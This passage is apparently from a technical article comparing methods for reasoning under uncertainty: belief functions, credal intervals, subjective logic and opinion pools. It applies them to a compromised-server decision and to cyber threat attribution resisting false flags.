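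Both approaches take a fraction of a second on a question the size of the server example, so speed doesn't justify an approximation there, though it could matter in a system that continuously updates thousands of opinions. The stronger argument for opinions is that an analyst can read, check and challenge each intermediate result, which is difficult with 10,000 samples.

Verreet's team tested BetaProbLog on a digital display whose segments sometimes fail to light up, using each method to infer which segments should have been on. BetaProbLog did better than both SLProbLog and a method based on probability intervals, but it was exactly as accurate as its parent language, ProbLog, which uses single probabilities. The second layer, which represents how much evidence supports each probability, makes no difference when the task is to pick the likelier answer.

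### Belief functions and probability intervals

The transferable belief model, which Philippe Smets developed from Dempster–Shafer theory, separates holding a belief from acting on it. An analyst combines belief masses, and the model converts them into probabilities only when a decision is due, by dividing any unassigned mass equally among the answers it covers.

For the fused opinion about the server, this adds half of 0.242 to the belief of 0.689 and gives 0.81, compared with 0.71 in subjective logic. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, since an equal split is the same as a base rate of 0.5. It changes the decision, because isolating the server at once becomes slightly cheaper than inspecting it.

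With an equal split, the analyst does not have to defend a base rate for a one-off event. But the split ignores that only about one in ten similar servers is compromised, and its result depends on how the analyst lists the possible answers. If the analyst divides "not compromised" into a faulty backup program and an authorised test, the intruder's share of the unassigned mass falls from a half to a third, and the probability of compromise falls to 0.77 with no new evidence.

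The transferable belief model shows conflict between sources more directly than subjective logic does. In its basic form, it multiplies the masses from independent, reliable sources and assigns the contradictory part to the empty set, which matches none of the listed answers. Two opposed opinions, (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2), put 0.64 on the empty set. Zadeh's example of two doctors puts 0.9999 there, a sign that at least one doctor is wrong or that the list of illnesses is incomplete. In subjective logic, cumulative fusion shows conflict only indirectly, through high values for both belief and disbelief.

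Cerutti and colleagues also tested Smets's generalised Bayesian theorem (listed as belief functions in the table above), the model's counterpart to Bayes' rule. Its actual error was nearly as low as that of the best methods, but with 100 observations it was 0.060, compared with a stated error of 0.026. To make this comparison, the researchers had to translate the belief masses back into Beta distributions, and Smets did not intend belief masses to describe the spread of an unknown probability. An analyst who reads them that way would be badly overconfident.

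Credal networks are more cautious. They give each probability an interval and work out the lowest and highest values the conclusion could have, which suits an organisation that must guard against the worst case. But the intervals tend to widen as they pass through a network, because each step allows for the extremes, so the stated errors in the table are too large. Verreet and colleagues add that intervals can't be used to calculate expected values, which the choice between isolating and inspecting the server required.

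For the test, Cerutti and colleagues converted each opinion into the interval from b to b + u. Analysts should not treat that interval as a guarantee. For the server, it runs from 0.69 to 0.93 but contains only about 56 per cent of the matching Beta distribution.

### Opinion pools and Bayes' rule for attributing attacks

Teuwen (2023), in *A Modular Approach to Automatic Cyber Threat Attribution using Opinion Pools*, proposes identifying who is behind an intrusion with several small models instead of one large one. Each model uses a single kind of evidence, such as domain names or attack techniques, and gives a probability for each known group. An opinion pool, a rule for merging probabilities from several people or programs, combines the results.

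The linear pool takes the plain average of the probabilities. The logarithmic pool multiplies them, takes the appropriate root and scales the results to add up to 1. Averaging keeps disagreement visible, while multiplying separates likely from unlikely groups more sharply. Teuwen combines the two in a "Pairing Aggregator", which merges every pair of modules with the logarithmic pool and then averages the results. This is partly meant to resist false flags, the traces that attackers plant to blame someone else.

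Suppose group A is the true culprit. The modules for techniques and infrastructure assign groups A, B and C probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), respectively. The malware contains planted traces of group C, which lead the malware module to assign (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) if the false flag is weak and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) if it is strong. The table shows the combined probabilities for A and C.

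| Rule | Weak false flag: A | C | Strong false flag: A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Pairing Aggregator | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Bayes' rule, equal base rates | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Bayes' rule, malware trusted at 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

If the three kinds of evidence are independent and the groups start out equally likely, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities without taking a root. It gives the sharpest results when the evidence is genuine, but the worst when one source is certain and wrong. In this example, pairing makes the strong false flag slightly more effective than the plain logarithmic pool does, because two of the three pairs contain the planted evidence.

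The last row averages the malware module's answer with an equal split among the three groups before applying Bayes' rule. This is trust discounting in probabilistic form, and it matters more than the choice between pools. Teuwen describes a survey of experts that gives some basis for the weights. The experts ranked general attack techniques and command infrastructure among the most trustworthy evidence for attribution, and local malware among the least.

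Teuwen's experiment suggests that the modular approach is at least as accurate as a single large model and can be more accurate. The Pairing Aggregator could also identify the wrong group less often than either simple pool. An investigator can see which module pointed to which group, and a team can replace one module without rebuilding the rest. The pools in the experiment weighted every module equally, although the formulas allow different weights.

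A single probability for each group can't show that a module has no evidence. If the malware module has no sample to examine and returns one third for each group, pooling its output with that of the techniques module lowers the probability of group A from 0.70 to 0.52 under either the linear or the logarithmic pool. In subjective logic the module would return a vacuous opinion, and cumulative or weighted fusion would leave A at 0.70. Bayes' rule would also leave A at 0.70, because evidence that is equally likely under every group doesn't change the probabilities.
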